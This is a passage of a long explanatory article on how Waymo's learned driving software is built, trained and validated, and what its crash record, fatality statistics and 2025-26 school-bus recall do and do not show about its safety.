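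2. A second part chooses a movement for each road user over the next half-second from a vocabulary of 169 tokens. Each token stands for a change from the previous movement. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in half a second, and the "no change" token moves it another 5 metres. Other tokens alter that movement in increments of about 28 centimetres, with 13 options along each of two axes, and 13 × 13 makes 169.

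3. The network takes everyone's latest movements into account and chooses again. It does this 16 times to produce an eight-second forecast.

4. Since the network draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, running it again gives a different future. The researchers ran it up to 512 times for each of eight copies of the network, and grouped the results into six representative futures, each with a probability.

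In step 2, the network picks everyone's movements at the same time, so nobody can react to anyone else until the next half-second. Seff and colleagues consider this realistic, because an unimpaired driver generally needs at least that long to lift a foot off the accelerator when the car in front brakes.

MotionLM is also trained much like a language model. It takes in what happened up to a given moment and learns to assign a high probability to what happened next. It ranked first on a public Waymo benchmark for forecasting pairs of interacting road users, beating the previous best by 6% on the main measure. It also predicted fewer impossible futures when each road user's forecast took account of the other's. The predicted positions overlapped in 2.9% of scenes, compared with 4.0% when the network forecast the two separately.

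The order of events matters when a planner uses such forecasts. For example, a Waymo car may be waiting behind a stopped car. In recordings, the rear car usually moves off after the front one does. Some models use the rear car's entire future path to predict what the front car will do. They can learn that the two movements go together and predict that the front car will move if the Waymo does, which makes driving forward look safe. MotionLM avoids this error because it allows only earlier movements to influence later ones.

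When the researchers deliberately let their model see the other road user's whole future, its accuracy score rose by 8.2%, compared with 3.7% for the version that respected the order of events. The less accurate version would still be better for planning, so, as with ChauffeurNet, engineers who relied on scores from recordings could have chosen the wrong model.

MotionLM didn't drive a car. Seff and colleagues left planning for future work, along with training smaller, faster versions that could run where time is short. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides by the Waymo engineer Vanhoucke, later presented the approach as "Driving as a Conversation". The slides also describe further training based on preferences between the model's outputs. In the examples, the simulated drivers got too close to pedestrians and to the car in front before this training, but yielded and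 stopped more like people afterwards.

### How much more data and computing help

The public dataset used for MotionLM contains about 570 hours of driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a design very similar to MotionLM's with nearly 800 times as many hours. Its dataset covers 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, although the abstract rounds the hours up to about 500,000.

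Waymo's safety drivers drove all of those miles themselves. The researchers chose these recordings for their quality and left out any driving by the software. This weakens the case that a company needs an engineered driver to collect training data for a learned one. The company would still need cars with good sensors and perception software, because the model took in the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights rather than raw images.

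The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used seven different computing budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. For each budget, they looked for the lowest loss, which here measures how poorly a model predicts what road users did next. The results fitted this formula:

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

C is the amount of computing used in training, and a and b are numbers fitted to the results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. L∞ is a floor that extra computing can't get below. A formula without a floor fitted less well, so the gains were already tapering off. Traffic may be unpredictable beyond a certain point. The researchers suspect that limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified description of the scene also contributed.

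Baniodeh and colleagues then worked out how best to divide additional computing between model size and training data. The ideal number of parameters grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the ideal number of training examples to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computing used for training. With ten times as much computing, the ideal model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. They describe model size as growing 1.5 times as fast as the data, by which they mean the ratio of the two exponents.

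For the same computing budget, the ideal driving model was about 50 times smaller than the ideal language model and needed far more examples. One likely reason is that most driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so it takes many recordings to cover the rarer manoeuvres. However, a small model is easier to run in a car.

To test whether larger models also drove better, the researchers briefly trained each model further to plan a path along a given route, then let it drive in 30-second simulated scenes. Some of the other road users followed their recorded movements, while others reacted. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as the computing used in the original training increased, in much the same pattern as the loss.

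ChauffeurNet had reported the opposite result, with the version that matched the expert more closely on recordings being the worse driver. Baniodeh and colleagues explain that earlier studies compared models with different designs and training goals, whereas theirs changed only the scale of a single design. If they're right, engineers can use scores on recordings to predict whether a bigger version of the same model will drive better, but the scores may still be unreliable for comparing different kinds of models. The researchers caution that their range of computing budgets was too narrow to establish a mathematical law for the failures. Their definition of failure also favors humanlike driving, which isn't quite the same as safe driving.

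The study also tested whether a model could learn to predict the Waymo car's path after training only on the other road users in each scene. Ten miles of this data were about as useful as two to three miles that also included the Waymo car's path. All the data was recorded by Waymo's cars, so it's unclear how well this would work with video from other sources. But the result suggests that a car with good sensors can collect useful examples of human driving even when software is driving it.

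## The learned driver in Waymo's current fleet

In autumn 2025, people outside Waymo still didn't know what kind of software drove its cars. Yoshida asked the company whether it had started using EMMA, a research model that turns camera images directly into a path, and a spokesperson didn't give a clear answer. In December, Waymo said that neural networks, which it trains together, propose each path, and a separate layer of software checks the path before the car follows it.

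The networks come from what the company calls the Waymo Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large model that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to several tasks. Waymo (2024) had used the name fourteen months earlier for a design that combined its own driving models with the general knowledge of vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and learn largely from internet data.

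### One scene, from sensors to path

Suppose a Waymo car turns into a street where a vehicle is on fire. The lane beside the burning vehicle is empty, so a planner that considered only free space would drive past. Waymo uses this example to explain what a VLM adds, but all three main parts of its model would help handle the scene.

The sensor fusion encoder combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar over time. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that the software uses all three types of sensor to form one picture of the street, rather than building a separate picture from each and then comparing them. If smoke hid a car from the cameras, for instance, radar might still pick it up.

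This encoder describes the street in two ways. One is a structured representation, which lists things like vehicles, lanes and signs in a form that people and other programs can inspect. The other is a set of embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning the network develops during training. Waymo has said little about what its embeddings contain, but Understanding AI suspects that they resemble those in *MoST*, a 2024 Waymo paper in which each object has its own list of numbers. A pedestrian's list might capture the position of the head, arms and legs.

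The driving VLM takes in camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, then trained it further on driving. It can recognise that a burning vehicle is a reason to stay away even if the lane is clear, and send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. According to Waymo, VLMs are too slow to control a car in real time and not good enough at judging where things are, so this one only gives the rest of the system "hints". A diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, includes written rationales among the VLM's outputs, though it's unclear whether the cars on the road produce them.

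The third part, the world decoder, uses the results from both encoders to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car. In this scene, it might predict that the driver ahead will reverse away from the fire, and generate a path that leaves room. It also produces detailed maps and signals that help the separate safety check.

A decoder of this kind can generate many possible paths, so something has to choose between them. Waymo hasn't explained how its cars do this, but Baniodeh and colleagues described one method in their 2025 scaling study. At each step in simulation, their planner drew 128 possible paths and gave each one a score:

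score(path) = (average distance to the other paths) − α · (progress along the route, compared with the average)

The planner chose the path with the lowest score. The first term favours a path that is typical of the whole set, and the second favours one that gets further, with α setting how much progress counts. If most of the 128 paths turned away from the fire and a few drove past it, the planner would normally choose one that turned away. Because it picks one of the paths it sampled, it can't average a path to the left of an obstacle with a path to the right and drive into the obstacle. The simulated car followed the chosen path for a tenth of a second, and then the planner started again.

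The real system also has to repeat its work quickly. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) says the car makes its driving decisions onboard within milliseconds, but gives no exact figure to compare with Junior's 300 milliseconds. The newest cars have 13 high-resolution cameras, and Waymo designed a chip to process the sensor data and run the fusion models. The onboard computer has two halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other fails.

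### What training the parts together adds

In Waymo's 2018 software, the planner couldn't use any information that the fixed layer between perception and planning left out. The current system uses embeddings, which can carry more information than that layer did, and training the parts together lets both encoders learn to encode the information the decoder needs.

Dolgov gave Cheeky Pint an example from San Francisco. A bus had stopped partly across the Waymo car's lane. When the light turned green, the car began to edge round the bus, then detected a pedestrian on the far side, slowed down and steered a little wider. The pedestrian then walked out from behind the bus. Dolgov at first thought the detection was noise or a coincidence, because none of the sensors can see through a bus. But lidar beams had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of the pedestrian's moving feet.

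A hand-written detector with a fixed threshold might well have discarded such a weak signal. But Dolgov chose this one recording because it surprised him, so it doesn't show how often the cars detect hidden pedestrians or slow down for people who aren't there.

A wider channel also makes shortcuts harder to find, because nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers it carries. Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden told Yoshida that end-to-end systems are more likely to learn "shortcuts", because each part of an older system had a smaller job that engineers could inspect more easily. Bansal and colleagues knew what ChauffeurNet's inputs meant, so they could stop it from learning a shortcut by hiding the car's past movements.

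### Why Waymo kept objects and lanes

Waymo kept the explicit list of objects and lanes, though it could in principle have dropped it if embeddings carry more information. Dolgov says such descriptions are "not sufficient, but they're not generality limiting". A car needs to know more than where the road and the other vehicles are, but knowing those things doesn't stop it from learning the rest.

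The list greatly reduces the computation needed for simulation. A driver that accepts only raw sensor data needs a simulator that produces new camera images and lidar readings every time the car moves. Baniodeh and colleagues could describe a whole scene to their model in 673 tokens, whereas a single high-resolution camera image typically has millions of pixels. *OPTED* (2026), a study of training methods for end-to-end driving, supports Dolgov's point about computation. It says reinforcement learning takes so much computation because the system needs a very large number of practice steps, and the simulator has to render what the sensors would detect at every step.

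*OPTED* separates the two by using a teacher that doesn't need rendered images. The student, which does need them, drives through recorded scenes, and training corrects it in the situations its own driving leads to. This takes far fewer rendered steps than training the student entirely by trial and error. Waymo's approach differs in detail but also avoids rendering when a simple description of the scene is enough.

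Some tests need realistic sensor data, which Waymo can also generate. Waymo (2026) introduced a model for this, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds. Engineers can change what the car does in a recorded event and see what would have happened next. The Decoder reported that the model can also create events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as an elephant in the road, a tornado or snow on a street lined with palm trees. How much a car learns from a generated elephant depends on whether the elephant moves like a real one and whether the simulated lidar readings match those real lidar would produce.

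Explicit objects also make it easier to write rewards. In 2022, Lu and colleagues penalised their network whenever it came within a metre of another vehicle. A program can calculate that penalty directly from a list of positions. With only images, another model would first have to estimate the distance, and any error in that estimate would carry into the reward.

Engineers who know what was in a street can also check the list to see whether the fusion encoder detected everything, without having to judge the car's driving at the same time. This is an advantage over a monolithic model. But the decoder uses the embeddings as well as the list, so a correct list doesn't prove that the decoder's path had a sensible basis.

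Keeping the list also costs money, because Waymo still needs labels to train its system to report objects and to test those reports. Software now does much of the labelling. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon told Yoshida that companies like end-to-end learning partly because they no longer have to pay people to label objects.

### Three teachers and three students

Waymo adapts the foundation model to three jobs. The Driver chooses how the car should move, the Simulator creates streets and road users for the Driver to practise with, and the Critic judges the driving. The jobs draw on some of the same skills. Predicting whether a cyclist will swerve helps the Driver avoid the cyclist and helps the Simulator produce a realistic one. The Driver and the Critic both have to tell good driving from bad.

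The resulting models are too large to run in a car, or to simulate and assess hundreds of millions of miles at a reasonable cost. Waymo therefore uses each as a teacher to train a smaller student model, a process called distillation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, which can contain more information than a recording. If a human driver waited behind a double-parked van, for example, the recording shows only that the driver waited. A teacher might assign a probability of 60% to waiting, 38% to passing slowly and 2% to passing fast. A student trained on those probabilities learns that passing slowly was also reasonable and that passing fast was not.

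Waymo says training a large teacher first produces better small models, and Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that an improvement to the foundation model now carries through to everything that comes after it. Neither has given figures for how much performance the student models lose compared with their teachers. Those figures matter because the published descriptions are mostly about the teachers, while the cars carrying passengers run a student model. Waymo does say the student Driver has the same basic structure as the foundation model.

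Baniodeh and colleagues found that a small model can make up some of the difference by drawing more possible futures. They drew between 8 and 1,024 futures from models of three sizes. A smaller model could match a larger one this way, up to a point where the extra computing would have been better used to run the larger model. They suggested that a car could use more computing in a crowded junction than on an empty road.

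### Learning in simulation and from the road

Two loops improve the Driver. The inner loop is reinforcement learning, in which the Driver practises in the Simulator and the Critic's judgements help determine its rewards and penalties. Dolgov, like Waymo's researchers before him, concluded that imitation alone is not enough.

The outer loop starts with the driverless cars on the road:

1. The Critic searches their recordings for poor driving. Feedback from riders and local communities also points to problems.

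2. Waymo generates better ways of handling the same events and adds them to the training data. It hasn't said how much of this is automatic.

3. The retrained Driver goes through the events again in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.

4. Waymo's safety team and managers decide whether to release the new version.

After the 2016 collision with the bus, Google's engineers changed the software's estimate of how likely buses were to yield. Today, Waymo could instead turn the collision into training examples in which the car waits for the bus, and then vary the bus's speed and position in simulation. Nobody would need to write a rule about large vehicles. Engineers would still have to make sure that the retrained Driver hadn't become worse at something else, such as merging in front of a bus that is letting it in.

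The Critic evaluates comfort and compliance with traffic law as well as safety. According to Waymo, it examines millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles, so engineers can work on the hardest cases. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver might end up evaluating its own driving.

That risk remains when the Critic and the Driver come from the same foundation model. If that model has never learned to recognise some hazard, the Driver may miss it, the Simulator may never generate it, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo can find such a gap through rider complaints, which don't depend on the model, or, much worse, through crashes.

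Waymo's release process is broader than the two loops. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. Waymo told the US Senate's commerce committee that no single measure captures the safety of the whole system, and that it also uses closed-course tests and traditional engineering methods. These tests and methods make Waymo less dependent on the Critic. But Waymo sets the criteria itself and decides whether it has met them.

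### A check on every path

The path the Driver proposes then has to pass a validation layer, a separate onboard system that can reject it. In 2021, Woven Planet had put a thin layer of hand-written rules on top of its learned planner. In August 2026, Waymo described its own layer as "AI-based" and mentioned reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. But it also said that the layer checks paths against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a "hard backstop".

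Some of these limits need no AI. The distance a car needs to stop is

distance = speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) needs 15 metres to stop if it can slow by 7.5 metres per second every second. A fixed rule could reject any path that brings the car within 15 metres of a stopped lorry at that speed, unless the car has room to steer round it. But if a pedestrian is standing on the kerb, the layer has to estimate whether the person will step out, which a braking formula can't do.

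Traffic law also needs interpretation. A car has to cross the centre line to pass a double-parked van, and a police officer may wave it through a red light. If the layer enforced the usual rules without exception, the car would get stuck in both cases. So Waymo's description could plausibly mean that the limits are fixed, while learned models work out which ones apply and whether a path is likely to break them. It could also mean that a learned model judges the path as a whole. In that case, "hard" would describe the layer's power to reject a path, and its judgement could still be wrong.

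It's also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but its 2025 description says the world decoder produces signals for validation and the structured representation makes the checks possible. If the layer relies on the same list of objects as the Driver, and a pedestrian is missing from that list, the layer could approve a path through the pedestrian.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in a million decisions and the layer misses one dangerous path in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in a billion decisions. But if half of the Driver's mistakes come from perception errors that the layer shares, and the layer misses all of those, a dangerous path gets through about once in two million decisions, or 500 times as often.

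Waymo hasn't said which sensors or models the layer uses, how often it rejects a path, how often it rejects a safe one, or what the car does after a rejection. Stopping is often the safest response on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous on a freeway. Outsiders can conclude from the layer's existence that Waymo doesn't rely on the Driver alone, but they can't tell how much safety it adds.

### Who taught the driver

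The evidence suggests that Waymo's learned driver was taught mainly by the example of people, not of the older software. Waymo long relied on manual driving data, and Baniodeh and colleagues left the software's own driving out of their study. That makes sense, because a network that copies older software will copy its faults too.

Waymo said in December 2025 that its fully autonomous mileage far exceeded its manual mileage. The difference is growing quickly. Dolgov said in 2026 that the fleet was covering more than four million driverless miles a week, a rate that would match the 5.6 million miles in the scaling study in about ten days. But mileage is a poor measure of how much each kind of data influences training. Most driverless miles are uneventful, and the outer loop searches for the ones where the car drove badly and replaces the car's actions with better ones.

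The learned driver, rather than the engineered one, drove most of those miles and so generated most of its own data. Waymo says that its autonomous data is growing exponentially, so most of it is recent and comes from the fifth-generation cars. Dolgov says AI became the "backbone" with that generation, though some of its early software may still have included hand-written planning.

The table sets out the main sources and whether each one required an engineered driver.

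| Source | What the Driver can learn from it | Did it require an engineered driver? |
|---|---|---|
| General data behind Gemini | What a fire or a police officer's hand signal means | No |
| Driving by Waymo's staff | How to follow a route smoothly and safely | No |
| Other road users, as recorded by Waymo's cars | How people drive and respond to one another | No |
| Practice in simulation | How to avoid collisions and recover from mistakes | No, though older software helped find hard cases |
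| Waymo's driverless service | Its own mistakes, and how people treat a car with no driver | Only until a learned driver could do the job |

The last row is the strongest part of Waymo's case. John Collison, who interviewed Dolgov for Cheeky Pint, pointed out that some people deliberately block driverless cars, which recordings of human drivers can't show. But Waymo hasn't published a comparison of drivers trained with and without this data. A company that started with a learned driver could also collect the same kind of data, if it could make that driver safe enough to send out alone.

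Waymo learned how to judge a driver and operate empty cars by running the engineered system, and those lessons probably mattered much more than the system's direct contribution to training.

### Doubts about combining the two approaches

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, spoke to Yoshida shortly before Waymo published its design. Koopman had heard speculation that Waymo was moving to end-to-end learning but didn't know whether it was true. He thought the move was probably a matter of "when, rather than if".

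Koopman called end-to-end learning "seductive" but "dangerous for safety". He said that it takes much less work to get the first 90% of the driving right, and that a new system can look better because nobody has used it long enough to find its problems. He wanted a middle layer that lets people "wiretap" what the system is doing, and said that no company had explained in detail how it would provide one. Bosch's Mathias Pillin had argued for a structured middle layer at a conference in Vienna that month, but had no clear answer when someone in the audience asked how interpretable it was.

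Cummings was more worried about unusual situations. She said that end-to-end learning works well in normal or near-normal conditions, but that cars could "fall apart" when events no longer match the patterns they have learned. She also mentioned a series of online videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic, which she said had never happened before. She guessed that Waymo might already be using end-to-end learning in a small number of cars.

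She was right that Waymo was moving in that direction, since its December description covers the cars in service. Her explanation for the videos is much less certain. A growing fleet gives people more chances to film mistakes, even if each car makes them no more often. To connect the wrong turns to the new software, she would need to know how many happened per mile before and after the change, and which version each car was running.

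Waymo's spokesperson told Yoshida that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety and performance at scale. The spokesperson said the company was combining the efficiency of end-to-end learning with "rich semantic understanding and robust evaluation". Yoshida found this vague and wrote that it remained a mystery how Waymo could combine two such different approaches.

The December description clears up much of that uncertainty. The two approaches are compatible because end-to-end training doesn't require a single undivided network. The VLM partly answers Cummings's concern, since it brings in knowledge of things that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered. The list of objects provides some of Koopman's wiretap, but the embeddings don't.

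Cummings said that a company claiming its car can do something should be able to point to test results that support the claim. Waymo has published the criteria it uses and a good outline of its design, but neither shows how the current Driver, or the layer that checks it, performed in testing. To judge whether the system is safe, outsiders have to rely mostly on the fleet's crash record, which accumulated while Waymo kept changing the software.

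## What the road results show, and what they do not

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By the same calculation, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

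The 95% figure comes from very few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies three crashes for its cars and about 58 for human drivers. Chance has a large effect on a count of three. The usual formula for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%.

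The published reduction in serious crashes has grown. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found an 85% reduction, as Boing Boing (2025) reported, and Waymo reports 92% at 170 million miles. At the same human crash rate, 92% also works out to about three serious crashes. So the cars seem to have had hardly any in the next 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 20. The count may be incomplete, though, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" until it gets the report.

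The table shows crashes that injured anyone, for the eight most common types.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles driving side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
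| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage figures from the company. Its results for junction and single-vehicle crashes point in the same direction.

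### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in each area. Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the human injury crash rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes when it compares serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

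Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with 4.8, the rate human drivers would average if they drove in the same places. Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for time of day, because the official mileage figures are yearly averages.

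The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Swiss Re, a reinsurer that works with Waymo, examined the effect of car age by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is much harder because nobody has good mileage figures for them.

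### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They kept the doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's crash count.

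That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice.

The result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two crashes.

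For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS rate is an average over the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the places where it drives most. If central San Francisco is much more dangerous than its suburbs, the IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage. It still shows 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 90% on Waymo's figures.

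Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside to get hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not a car is empty, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

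The comparison leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, as well as crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. For example, the data don't include a robotaxi blocking an ambulance unless there is also a crash.

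### How many miles it takes to prove a low death rate

Deaths are so rare that a good record can easily be luck. If they happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, this probability has to be 5% or less. That requires n to be at least about 3/r.

More than 39,000 people die on US roads in a year, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that they do better than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the human rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. Across that range, the required distance would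 be 210 to 270 million miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles would have been just about enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers' if nobody had died. But Reyes Law, a law firm, counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026, though it notes that the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the most recent crash, in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty robotaxi. A fair comparison has to include such crashes, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

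Once fatal crashes have occurred, the question is how likely a company would be to have that few if its cars were as dangerous as human drivers. With k fatal crashes, the probability of having k or fewer is

e^(−x) · (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^k/k!), where x = rn

The mileage has to be high enough to bring this down to 5%. The first fatal crash raises the required x from 3.0 to 4.7, so the cars have to drive nearly 60% further.

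The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it counts people killed on all kinds of roads, while the Waymo count is of vehicles involved in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets. The IIHS study allows a closer comparison, as it found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table gives the mileage needed at each rate.

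| Fatal crashes so far | Necessary value of x | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million | 140 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 400 million | 220 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 520 million | 290 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 650 million | 350 million |

Two of the three fatal crashes happened before the end of June 2026. Over the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by then, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes at the local rate. If Waymo were no safer than those drivers, the probability of it having two or fewer would be about 6%, so it just missed the 5% standard. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The third crash, in Dallas, raised the distance needed to meet the standard to about 350 million miles. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that 20 weeks after the end of June.

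The analysis so far treats Waymo as a single driver with a fixed death rate, but the company keeps changing the software. Miles driven in 2022 are weak evidence about a version released in 2026. Koopman doubted for the same reason that an older system's safety record could carry over to a learned one. Simulation can help by testing a new version on old crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend on how accurately Waymo reproduced what the people did.

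### More cities, and what that says about generality

Waymo took about eight years to go from its first rider-only trips in 2017 to a public service in four cities. In 2026 it opened in four more on a single day, which, together with Atlanta, makes at least nine. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) estimates that 2,895 cars are nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, so the total is close to 4,000. According to reports in October 2026, Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000.

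The faster pace suggests the driver needs less work for each new city than it used to. The pace is weak evidence by itself, because opening a city also takes cars, depots, maps, staff and permission, and Waymo has far more money for these than it had in 2017. The company was also preparing several cities at once. BGR's article on the school bus recall, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, listed seven cities Waymo was looking to enter, including Dallas, Houston and Detroit.

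Crash rates in the newer cities are better evidence. Waymo's cars had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix, where they have driven longest, and 0.67 in San Francisco. All four rates are far below those of human drivers. If the driver had learned mainly the habits of Phoenix and San Francisco, it should have done noticeably worse in Austin and Atlanta. The absence of serious injuries in Atlanta is much weaker evidence, because human drivers would have caused only about two over the same distance.

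These are still warm cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Two recalls in 2026 show other limits. NHTSA warned in one that the software might slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it, and in the other that a car might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep going at speed. Waymo first responded to the flooding problem by tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps, and to the construction zone problem by restricting freeway driving.

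### Passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to pick up or drop off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back, which is one of the clearest rules in traffic law.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to break the law on stopping for school buses. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars usually slowed down or stopped for the bus, but some then set off again too early. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could determine that a correctly stopped car was blocking the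 school bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way.

The first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated the software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

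Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by then. In one, a Waymo drove past while a student was still in the road. The district said five had happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the updates. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall.

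The correction didn't end the violations. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January 2026, and that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had opened its own inquiry. One case from 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

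In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so we can't tell whether "most" means a dozen or a hundred. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays and the first months of a new school year.

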